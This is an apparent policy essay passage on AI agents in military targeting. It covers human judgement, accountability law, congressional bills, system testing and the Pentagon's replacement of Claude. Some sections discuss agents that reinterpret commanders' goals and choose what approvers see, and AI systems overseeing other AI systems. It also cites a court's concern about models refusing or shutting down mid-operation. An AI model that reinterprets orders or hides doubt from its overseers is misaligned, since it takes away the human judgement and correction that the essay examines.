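An alert officer with plenty of time might still have little influence if an agent has already completed most of the task. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) argues that some uses of language-model agents cannot meet the standard of human judgement that governments have been discussing. She is mainly concerned with data fusion, which combines many sources into one account of what is happening.

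Davidovic identifies four features that make agents good at this. An agent takes the initiative, for example by sending another drone to the barn without asking. It interprets messy material, such as a patrol's note about a "long truck". It divides a commander's order into smaller goals and reorders them when circumstances change. It also remembers earlier cases, so if tree shade altered the colour of a vehicle last week, it may accept a lower confidence score this time. In older systems, people or training determined in advance when the software had to consult someone. An agent can decide this as it goes, and even when developers write a rule for it, a language model interprets the rule.

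Her argument can be put in five steps:

1. Proposals for governing military AI call for human judgement in the kill chain. For example, the draft text in the UN talks on autonomous weapons refers to "context-appropriate human judgment and control".
2. People want this for different reasons, including safety, responsibility and human dignity. At a minimum, though, somebody's judgement must help explain why a strike happened.
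3. The main explanation for why forces struck one target and not another usually lies in the goals of the operation and in how someone selected and interpreted the data.
4. When agents fuse the data and manage the battle, they do most of that selecting and interpreting, and they also reinterpret the commander's goals.
5. A person who approves the result therefore does not supply the judgement that the proposals require.

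One of the three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She accepts that a human does not have to decide at every step, but replies that an agent that rewrites its plan and draws on its own memory may act in ways that neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions explain.

Another option is for people to supervise the agent while it works. She takes this more seriously, but she thinks the agent would process far too much for a person to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI system to interpret it. She considers it an open question whether it is enough for people to oversee an AI that oversees another AI.

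The last objection is the official position that a human makes the final decision. Davidovic compares that human to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was seen near a murder and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers to charge him, but an innocent man faces trial mainly because of what the officer left out.

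The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a signature is enough. It also shows that the argument depends on how a military uses the agent. A prosecutor who demanded the whole file would find the video, and her judgement would then matter a great deal. Likewise, if an officer could see what the agent discarded, send her own drone and wait for the result, her decision would help explain the outcome, particularly if she refused. Step 5 holds when the approver sees only what the agent selects for her, which is probably the case at 36 seconds per strike.

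Commanders have always relied on others to select their information. Davidovic argues that those others used to be people, whose judgement still counted as human judgement and whom somebody could question afterwards. This difference matters for responsibility but less for safety, because a family in a farmhouse is in the same danger whether a person or a machine overlooks them.

She also limits her claim to some agents and some tasks, and accepts that human control can reduce the risks of simpler object-recognition software. It isn't publicly known how much of this work the Pentagon's agents do.

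### The case for faster software

Supporters say the same tools could improve human judgement. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports their argument that AI could reduce the mental burden on commanders and give them a better picture of the situation. An officer who no longer copies coordinates between systems has more time to ask who lives in the farmhouse. An agent could also use the minutes before an approval to look for reasons not to strike, including forgotten notes like the one about the school in Minab.

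This answers part of Davidovic's argument. Without an agent's selection, often nobody looks at most of the data, and the approver is no better informed. But the officer gains time only if her commander lets her use it to examine the farmhouse. If the saved minutes go to the next target, the software has increased output without improving her judgement.

### The September hearing and the proposed remedies

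On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to keep control because AI reduces the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern extended beyond weapons that select their own targets.

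The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or its suppliers. The commission also put Abraham's article on Lavender into the record. The hearing is therefore good evidence of critics' concerns, but it added little about how long US officers take to approve a target.

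A minimum review time is the simplest remedy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. The group treats this as the minimum, below which human judgement is presumed unreliable, and says that training and interface design matter too. The rule would forbid the 3.6-second approvals in the calculation above. But it would still let one person approve 720 strikes an hour, and five seconds is less time than the West Point cadets were given to look at a wing and a tail. A longer minimum for planned strikes would be easy to meet, since the staff usually have hours or days.

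Requiring independent evidence would do more to improve the quality of the check. The bill that Axios describes would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after it became law, with an exemption for missile defence. This would help with a false detection like the pipe truck, but much depends on what counts as a source. An old database entry written by a person would count, and checking against one could have confirmed the school in Minab as a military target. A new satellite image that software had compared with an old one would be far more useful, but it might not qualify. A better rule would require evidence that the recommendation did not already rely on.

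Militaries could also require commanders to give a reason for each approval, such as one fact from outside the recommendation that shows what the vehicle is. Commanders would then have to look for such a fact, and investigators would have a record of it. Writing reasons for 100 strikes would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. But officers might paste in the same sentence every time or let a chatbot write it.

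Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Their own results cast some doubt on this, because participants had already chosen an answer before the robot spoke, and most of them still gave it up when the robot disagreed. Forming a view first probably helps most when the officer can go back to the evidence afterwards.

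These rules all take time, and a commander who wants more strikes will be tempted to rush them. A limit on the number of strikes per hour would address that. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one approver can handle six strikes an hour, and 100 strikes an hour require 17 approvers. A military could base the limit on the number of qualified people on duty, and raise it by training more. The House version of the annual defence bill could include such a rule. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the bill would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends targets or materially influences decisions to use force.

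With the limit in place, some real launchers would escape before an approver got to them, and they might fire on a city. An exemption for defence against incoming missiles solves part of this problem. For the rest, a senior commander would need the power to lift the limit. Commanders would most want to use that power on the first day of a war, when they also have the longest lists of old targets to check.

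## Who is accountable for an AI-supported strike

A commander who lifts a limit on strikes and a clerk who leaves an old database entry unchanged may each have to answer for it later. "Who is accountable?" combines four questions: who had the authority to decide, who must explain what happened, whom a court or a superior can punish, and who owes redress to the people harmed.

An official who says that a commander is always accountable usually means that the commander had the authority to refuse the strike. This doesn't mean that a court could convict her, or that a victim's family would receive anything.

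### Six parties and one wrong record

Suppose two errors from the earlier examples happen together. The target database still lists the barn as the army storehouse it was until 2015, so the analyst thinks it plausible that a launcher would be there. She accepts the model's label for the pipe truck, although the confidence score is only 0.62 and is based on a single image. The platform passes the label on without the score, and the commander approves a strike that kills the farmer.

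| Party | Authority | What it must explain | Possible punishment | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Accept or reject the label | Why one image was enough | Discipline, if she neglected a duty | None personally |
| Data owner | Correct or withdraw the entry | Why nobody rechecked the barn | Discipline, if a particular person had that duty | None personally |
| Developer | Design the model and the screen | Why the score disappeared | Mainly contract penalties | Usually limited to fixing the software |
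| Programme office | Choose what users receive | Why it accepted that design | Discipline or removal | None personally |
| Approving commander | Order or refuse the strike | What she checked | Discipline, or prosecution if she had criminal intent | None personally |
| State | Set the rules and provide the staff | How its forces came to kill a farmer | No prison or criminal record | Reparation, if it broke international law |

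The commander, who had the most authority over the strike, was the least able to see what had gone wrong. The data owner could have prevented the error with a phone call but did not make the decision to attack.

### The law of targeting

Three rules of the law of war matter most here. They appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The US has not joined the protocol, but Just Security notes that the rules are widely recognised as binding custom.

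Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, judged by the circumstances at the time, so the barn's use before 2015 is irrelevant. In the US reading, an attack complies if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. A careful commander misled by a false record has therefore not broken the rule on that reading, though one who acted sincerely but carelessly may have.

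When in doubt, attackers must presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is civilian. Software can affect whether anyone feels that doubt. If the model is well calibrated, a score of 0.62 means a 38% chance that the vehicle is not a launcher. The law sets no percentage at which doubt begins, but a commander who saw that figure would have had to think about it.

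Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The false label exaggerates the advantage of the strike, and the false record makes it seem unlikely that civilians are nearby. The commander could weigh harm against advantage conscientiously and still reach the wrong answer. For this reason, Just Security's analysis of Minab examines not only whether the estimate of harm looked acceptable, but also whether adequate precautions went into it.

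The duty to take precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, so planners can do less about a vehicle that may leave within forty minutes than about a building that has been on a list for years. Better software can therefore make the duty more demanding. If a program can compare a current image of the barn with last week's in seconds, planners will find it hard to argue that they had no time to check.

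Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, applies the duty to take precautions to how the software is set up. She writes that planners can choose which datasets such platforms use, and that the platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. If somebody fed outdated data into a platform, she argues, failing to configure it properly would itself violate that duty. The duty would then extend to people who may have done their work months before the strike. Her argument depends on what the particular system could do, but the reports of built-in alerts before the Minab strike suggest that one relevant platform could flag old intelligence.

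### Why an honest mistake may not be a crime

Breaking these rules isn't automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty governing the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. An officer who mistakes a pipe truck for a launcher intends to hit a launcher, even if she was careless. The US is not a party to the statute, but many of its allies are.

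Just Security concludes that the Minab strike, as then understood, fell well short of a war crime under the statute, because even gross negligence is not enough and nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school.

Bo agrees that a failure to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but thinks it can help prove one. A gross failure to verify a target may be evidence that the attackers intended to hit civilians or consciously accepted the risk. She thinks the failures at Minab are so apparent that it would be hard to argue that the people responsible did neither.

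Part of this disagreement is about the law. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, whereas the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, the conscious acceptance of a risk, as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians. The rest of the disagreement depends on facts that the Pentagon has not published. Neither analysis covers the reports that commanders approved targets despite warnings about old intelligence. A general warning about a long target list would do little to prove intent, because it would not show that a commander knew one building was a school, but it would strengthen a case based on recklessness, because the commander would have known that some entries could be wrong. The UN mission that considered the strike a war crime needed only reasonable grounds, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

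Command responsibility is a separate basis for punishing commanders, who are criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. The Rome Statute applies this to military commanders who knew or should have known of the crimes. Just Security describes the test as knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, but the statute uses that wording for civilian superiors.

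That lower standard would not establish command responsibility in the barn example, because the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and the analyst made an honest mistake. Software cannot commit a crime either. A commander who ordered an unlawful attack would be liable for her own act only if she had the necessary intent.

Dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, is a more promising charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that anyone meant to harm a civilian. If a sergeant's job was to recheck the barn's entry every two years and she failed to do it, she could be guilty. If nobody had that job, or three people had to maintain 40,000 entries, it would be much harder to find a guilty individual. Just Security adds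 that Article 92 applies only to uniformed service members, which would exclude a civilian at an intelligence agency or an engineer at a software company.

### What the state owes

International law treats the conduct of a country's armed forces as the conduct of the state, even if soldiers exceed their orders. A claim against the state doesn't require proof that any one person is guilty, and it can combine what several offices did. Suppose one US office has a note that a farmer lives by a barn, and a commander in another office orders a strike on the barn. A court trying the commander would have to determine what she knew, but a claim against the United States could rest on the fact that its forces had the information and failed to use it.

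The state is not automatically responsible for a mistake. If its forces took all feasible precautions and acted on a reasonable belief, the US would argue that it broke no rule. But inadequate precautions can make the state responsible even when no individual had the intent needed for a crime. In Just Security's view, using years-old intelligence to strike a fixed site is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible, particularly when unclassified satellite images showed the school.

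A state responsible for an unlawful strike owes reparation, normally to the other state. This can mean restoring what it damaged, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong. The farmer's family would struggle to sue in an American court, because US law excludes most claims arising from combat. The US sometimes offers condolence payments without admitting to breaking the law.

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade led to discipline and compensation but no criminal convictions. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The US paid $28 million for the damage to the embassy and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and it called the second payment voluntary.

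States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Just Security argues that this duty applies whether or not the government admits responsibility, and that the law requires a thorough, independent and public investigation of Minab. The rules it cites clearly support a duty to investigate, but offer weaker support for a duty to publish the result. An internal inquiry could therefore satisfy much of the law without giving the families an explanation.

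### A directive written for weapons

In his June memorandum, President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 by 3 September, but no revision appears to have been published. The public version is therefore still the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

Under that version, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an "urgent military need" (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

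The review would apply to a missile that mistook the pipe truck for a launcher and killed the farmer without further input, but not to MSS if the software made the same mistake and an officer approved the strike that killed the farmer.

The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. This category includes weapons that show the operator possible targets or rank the ones she has selected. MSS, the drone and its missile would fit this category fairly well if the Pentagon treated all three as one weapon system. But semi-autonomous weapons do not generally need the senior approvals, so classifying the system this way would not by itself add much scrutiny.

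In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande read the June memorandum as support for extending the directive to software that selects and engages targets by itself. The memorandum places accountability at every level of command and requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems.

Some members of Congress would go further. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, told Air & Space Forces Magazine would be a "big change". The *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Adam Schiff, would define an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Because of the "or", a system that only identifies launchers could qualify. But the definition begins with "a weapon system", and a court or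 a Pentagon lawyer could decide that software on a server isn't one.

### Does the software need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the protocol's parties to check whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. The US is not bound by the article but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

On the narrow view, MSS provides information, like a map or a radio, and so does not need a weapons review. On the broader view, a program that proposes the target, the munition and the direction of attack is part of the method of warfare and should be reviewed. The broader view is more persuasive for functions that directly shape a strike. It would be excessive for MSS's weather display, and a review of the whole platform would have to cover thousands of functions unrelated to force.

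A sensible test would be whether an error in the function could change whom or what the forces attack. This test would require a review of the detector, the ranking program, and a language model that turned "important missile batteries" into a search.

Even then, a legal review would not have saved the farmer. Reviewers examine whether forces can lawfully use a system as intended. They could object that the platform hides confidence scores or mixes checked and unchecked records, but they could hardly discover that one barn had changed hands. US reviews are not normally public, so outsiders cannot tell whether MSS has had one.

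### Is the commander's responsibility enough?

One view is that existing rules put responsibility in the right place. Commanders have always relied on scouts, maps and intelligence reports that they could not fully check, and they remained responsible for their orders. A military court can ask whether an officer took reasonable care without understanding a neural network. Just Security likewise maintains that nobody can delegate the legal duty of verification to an algorithm, and that a human must remain accountable at the point of approval.

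A clear rule that the commander answers for a strike also gives her a practical reason to demand better evidence, or to refuse when she doesn't get it. If she could blame the developer, she might check less.

The opposing view is that integration can spread responsibility among so many people that none of them has enough of it to be held accountable. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. In the barn example, the commander relied on the analyst, who relied on the database. The data owner assumed that somebody would recheck the entry before a strike, and the developer built the screen that the programme office had accepted. Each of them could have a reasonable explanation for their part in the strike that killed the farmer.

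AI can also make the cause harder to trace. Bo warns that opaque systems could seriously hamper investigators. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap" for agents. Today's technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person could validly grant the permission. The paper proposes registering AI systems and tying each to an identified legal person. A register would help investigators decide whom to question. But blaming an officer who had no power to inspect or stop the agent would be unfair and would not make the next strike safer.

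The two views partly address different questions. Existing rules establish who had authority over the strike and identify a commander who must explain it. They are much less effective when ten people each make a small, careless error, and on their own they do nothing for the family.

Much of the accountability gap comes from how a military assigns duties. If a named person has to verify each type of record by a certain date, that person can be disciplined under existing law for neglecting it. If the programme office must approve any change that hides a confidence score, somebody has to explain that decision. A military could assign these duties without a new treaty. It would also have to give the people responsible enough staff and time to carry them out, or the arrangement would mainly make scapegoats of junior personnel.

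### What a useful record must preserve

Investigators cannot apply any of these rules without knowing what happened. They need a record of the information as it stood when the commander made her decision, because the platform will have changed by the time they arrive.

| Item | In the barn example | What investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | The barn's entry that morning, last checked in 2014 | Whether the error was already in the database |
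| Model version | The detector and its settings | Whether the image produces the same label again |
| Recommendation | "Launcher", 0.62, with a suggested missile | What the software proposed |
| Alternatives | Other weapons, a second sensor, or waiting | Whether she had a safer option, and could see it |
| Changes | The removal of the score | Where the doubt disappeared |
| Approver | The commander, and those who checked before her | Whom to question |
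| Time | Opened at 9:12:40, approved at 9:13:16 | That she had at most 36 seconds |

A database that keeps only its latest version would be useless for this purpose. If a clerk corrected the barn's entry after the strike, investigators would find an accurate record and might wrongly blame the commander for ignoring it. The record should also show what was on each person's screen, since the commander may never have seen the 0.62 even if it was in the database.

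Language models make the recommendation harder to document. A model can explain fluently why it chose the launcher, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. The original request, the documents the model retrieved and the output are more dependable evidence.

Bo mentions audit trails based on blockchain, which makes later changes to a record easy to notice. This would help investigators who suspected tampering, but it would not show whether the original entry was accurate. An ordinary log controlled by an independent office might work equally well.

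An enemy who stole such a log could learn how US forces choose targets, so most of it would have to stay secret. But the military needs the information too. Central Command has already said that it did not know what role AI had played in one strike.

### Clear lines and an unnamed director

Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026 promised that making MSS a program of record would "create clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management", according to DefenseScoop. This promise was about running the programme, so it could help establish who has to fix a faulty screen, but it doesn't determine who is accountable for a strike.

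Even for the programme, responsibility is divided among several organisations. A false label could involve NGA, Palantir, the Army and Stanley's office, and the record of the barn could come from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Each organisation might know exactly what it is responsible for and still assume that another one checks whether the pieces work together.

In November, the Pentagon declined to confirm who directs MSS and did not provide a current organisation chart. Vincent reports that an anonymous source said Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the post and that several other senior roles were unfilled. The website of the renamed Super Intelligence Office listed only two leaders, Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes, though earlier versions named more.

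Savan Kong, a former chief experience officer at the department, said that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." The public and the companies that supply the programme cannot question an official whose identity the Pentagon withholds. The programme may well have a director, whom members of Congress may know, and staff changes are normal after a reorganisation. If the post is empty, the problem is more serious, because MSS has over 100,000 users.

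### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress mostly sets rules for military AI through the annual defence authorisation act. The requirements it has enacted on Directive 3000.09 are mostly reporting duties. The table draws on Basumallik and colleagues for the enacted laws, and on Arms Control Today and Air & Space Forces Magazine for the bills.

| Act or bill | Main requirement | Status |
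|---|---|---|
| 2024 act | Brief Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 | Law |
| 2025 act | Report each year until 2029 on approved and deployed lethal autonomous weapons | Law |
| 2026 act, section 1061 | Notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive, with the reason and expected duration | Law |
| 2026 act, section 1533 | Create a common framework for assessing and governing the department's AI models | Law, with the framework due in June 2027 |
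| 2026 act, section 1535 | Set up a committee on advanced AI, whose strategy must include guardrails for human decisions | Law, with a report due on 31 January 2027 |
| 2027 bill, Senate committee | Ensure "ultimate human responsibility", keep targeting records and collect reports of incidents | Proposed |
| 2027 bill, House committee | Extend the directive to mission planning | Proposed |

The waiver notices are an improvement, since Congress would learn in writing when the Pentagon had skipped its own review. But software outside the directive needs no approval, and therefore no waiver, so the Pentagon could greatly expand the role of MSS in targeting without sending Congress any notice under section 1061.

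Section 1533 should apply to MSS, because it covers major AI systems with at least 500 users a year. But Congress did not define terms such as "governance structures", and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to complete the first assessments. The committee under section 1535 has no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign by the end of June that the committee was set up on time, although the Pentagon did not have to announce it.

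The Senate committee's bill for 2027 comes closest to requiring the record described above. It would require systems to preserve "target selection data and logic", let people intervene, and report failures and near misses to a central repository. The military could learn a great deal from near misses in which no one died, such as a pipe truck that a second analyst recognised in time. But the preserved data and logic would not necessarily include the alternatives the commander rejected or how many seconds she spent deciding.

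The bill's scope is less clear. Its text largely follows a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) from the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which requires human judgement for AI-enabled autonomous weapons. It also includes parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, whose own bill in the U.S. Congress covers any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates. Kelly's wording would clearly include decision support. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" does not specify which systems are covered, which human is responsible, or for what.

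Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) also wrote to Hegseth in June, asking how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a quick revision of the directive sped up the use of new weapons, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. If the Pentagon has revised the directive without publishing it, the 2024 act still requires it to brief the defence committees, so Congress may know more than the public.

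In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate on its 2027 bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released new versions on 8 December. The final act may differ from the committees' drafts. Until one of these proposals becomes law, Congress has no specific statutory right to learn which record, model and recommendation led to a particular strike.

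## How the system is tested as it changes

A record of which model labelled the pipe truck is more useful to investigators if someone tested that version beforehand. Testing each version of MSS beforehand is hard because its parts keep changing. Developers retrain the detectors, Palantir updates the platform, officers change jobs, and in 2026 the Pentagon replaced the language model in a system with tens of thousands of users.

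### A model, a platform, an officer and a chain

Testers can examine the model, the software around it, the person using it, or the whole chain under realistic conditions.

| Object | A test with the launcher | An error the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Show the detector 1,000 labelled images of launchers and other trucks | The platform drops the confidence score |
| Software | Enter a known record and check that every field arrives intact | The officer never opens the image |
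| User | Give officers right and wrong recommendations and count what they accept | The farm's database entry is ten years old |
| Whole chain | Hide vehicles and decoys on a range and run every step from sensor to order | Anything the exercise did not include |

A good test result for the model is fairly weak evidence that the whole chain works well. Suppose the detector mislabels 10 of 1,000 vehicles. The platform then attaches 20 of the 990 correct labels to the wrong vehicle, and officers catch half of the 30 errors, which leaves 15. If developers made the detector perfect, the platform would still make 20 errors and officers would miss 10. The model's error rate would fall from 1% to zero, but the share of wrong targets reaching the crews would fall only from 1.5% to 1%.

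A poor result for the model doesn't rule out the whole system either, because a mediocre detector may be acceptable in a chain with a second sensor and an analyst who isn't rushed.

Tests of the whole chain are expensive, so partial tests are more common. The Air Force's DASH experiments, for example, tested tools and crews on simulated problems, so they did not test whether sensors could detect targets.

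### Three thousand trials without an error

Suppose the Pentagon wanted to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of no errors in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. About 3,000 trials without an error would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

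| Trials without an error | Error rate they rule out | Average errors in 13,000 strikes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 1,300 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 130 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 13 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 |

US forces struck about 13,000 targets in Iran, one of which was the school in Minab. Over that many targets, a system that only just met the standard would still have made 13 errors on average. If the system makes one error during the test, the testers need about 4,740 trials to support the same conclusion, and if it makes two, they need about 6,300.

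The trials must also be independent. Three thousand frames of one truck are closer to one trial than to 3,000. If testers take all their targets from one well-kept database, they will miss the errors that an outdated database would cause in many places at once.

A computer can quickly run a detector on 3,000 images, but a trial of the whole chain needs people. If each trial took one crew half an hour, 3,000 trials would take that crew 1,500 hours, or about 188 eight-hour days. Seven crews could finish in 27 days. An organisation in a hurry will be tempted to test the detector thoroughly but run very few trials of the whole chain.

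### Snow, decoys and new uses

Test results also depend on the conditions. If only 60 of the 3,000 trials take place in snow and all 60 are error-free, the error rate in snow could still be almost 5%. Maven's desert-trained models did badly in the Ukrainian winter, and testers would have had little warning from an average of results from mostly dry terrain. Testers should publish separate results for each kind of terrain and weather, with the number of trials for each.

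An average score is even less useful against an enemy who adapts. If one camouflage pattern defeats the detector but appears in only 1 of every 1,000 test images, it barely affects the score. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every launcher. Testers need people who try to fool the system, as the Marines did with their cardboard box, and who try again after each update.

Missing data needs a different test, in which somebody switches off a feed without telling the officers. In the earlier example with two independent sensors, 77% of the flags were right when camera and radar agreed, but only 15% were right with the camera alone. If the radar fails but the map still shows the same yellow outline, officers may trust it as much as they did when both sensors worked.

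The software can also stay the same while its use changes. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute borrows the term "deployment bias" for the use of a model in ways its developers did not intend. Lauren Kahn, the CSET researcher who studied the West Point cadets, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that in an early version of this system, the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, on top of existing software and without any connection to weapons. A test of how well it summarised reports would have suited that use, but would provide little evidence about an agent that searches continuously and chooses which developments a commander sees.

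### What survives an update

An earlier result carries over if the update could not have affected it.

| Change | Results that still hold | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter confidence threshold | The detector's scores, from which testers can recalculate recall and precision | How officers handle the shorter list |
| Redesigned screen | Tests of the detector | Whether officers still notice a low score |
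| Retrained detector | Tests of how the platform passes on records | The detector itself, and whether officers catch its errors |
| New language model | Tests of the detector | Everything the model writes or searches for, and how people check it |
| Same software in a new region | Tests of whether records arrive intact | The detector, the map data and the whole chain |

Testers can often check whether an update has changed the system's outputs by running stored cases through the old and new versions. If the outputs are identical, the old test results for those cases still hold. This is harder with a language model, which may word the same answer differently each time, so someone has to judge whether the meaning has changed.

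An updated model can also make new errors even when it makes fewer overall. Suppose the old model gets 20 of 1,000 stored cases wrong and its replacement gets 12 wrong, but only three of those 12 are cases the old model also got wrong. Officers who had learned to watch for the old model's mistakes would recognise only those three.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires this kind of retesting. If a weapon changes after its initial operational test, developers must repeat earlier software tests to check that its safety features still work. The directive does not clearly apply to MSS. A broader Pentagon manual, 5000.101, has covered operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems since December 2024. But in his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the chief AI office to align all existing AI guidance with his new orders, which may have affected how the department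 applies the manual.

### Ninety days and thirty days

Soldiers used MSS in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, developers fixed what went wrong, and soldiers tried out the revised system in the next exercise. Each cycle took 90 days. These exercises come closer to testing the whole chain than tests on stored images do, because real users work with real sensors and sometimes fire real weapons.

Hegseth wants commercial models to arrive faster than that. The strategy requires the chief AI office to agree with suppliers on a schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The office must be able to deploy a new model that quickly but need not deploy every one. Suppliers have a good reason to keep up because the Department of War makes deployment within 30 days a primary criterion for future purchases.

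Hegseth also orders the department to "eliminate blockers" in contracting, hiring, "test and evaluation and certification", and other areas. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts some testing rules as obstacles, though he could just mean removing whatever delays the tests. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute. It cannot waive tests required by law, but it can apparently waive the test rules in the directive and the manual, which are departmental policy.

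The strategy measures success by speed of deployment, amount of use and effect on the mission. The effect on the mission could include errors, but the public text doesn't mention them. The only benchmark it explicitly requires for the models is for "objectivity", in a passage about ideological tuning.

How much a system is used is a particularly weak measure of its quality. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who refuses to see staff about a piece of work unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official reasonably wants them to learn a new skill, but the rule raises usage whether or not AI improves the work.

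Feinberg wrote in his March memo that making MSS a program of record would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", according to DefenseScoop. The Department of War also promised that Agent Network would undergo rigorous testing and operational evaluation throughout "development and fielding", so some of the testing will happen after commanders start using it. Neither passage names the standards or the testers. A former senior defence official suspected that the rushed transition of MSS had left security flaws, and asked how anyone knew the system was as secure as it should be.

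Independence is also a concern. Emil Michael's research and engineering office receives the monthly reports on speed and runs the Barrier Removal Board. Under Feinberg's memo, the office also decides whether the security risks of MSS are acceptable. Its staff may take that decision very seriously, but they have to weigh the risks against a deadline they are also responsible for meeting.

The Pentagon has an independent tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 and who reports to both Congress and the secretary. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. A small office can still set standards and review tests run by others, but it will find it harder to observe those tests, particularly if models change every month. GAO, Congress's auditor, is also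 independent, but its 2025 review of CJADC2 covered investment, progress and data sharing, not how often MSS is right.

### Replacing Claude

The most public major update to MSS began with the contract dispute with Anthropic. For some time, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

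Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Hegseth argues that a supplier's restrictions could endanger military operations. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a majority of the appeals court in Washington accepted Hegseth's argument and cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

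Tests could settle only part of this disagreement. The Pentagon could count how often a model refuses a lawful request in an exercise and how often a weapon guided by the model picks the wrong target, but those counts would not settle whether the government should be free to use AI for mass surveillance if the law permits it.

The courts have reached opposite results under the two laws that Hegseth used. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The case was still open on 20 November,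 when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon, without waiting for the courts, was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that MSS had switched "months ago". BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October. The formal designation came in early March, so the replacement in MSS, including any tests, probably took no more than about four months.

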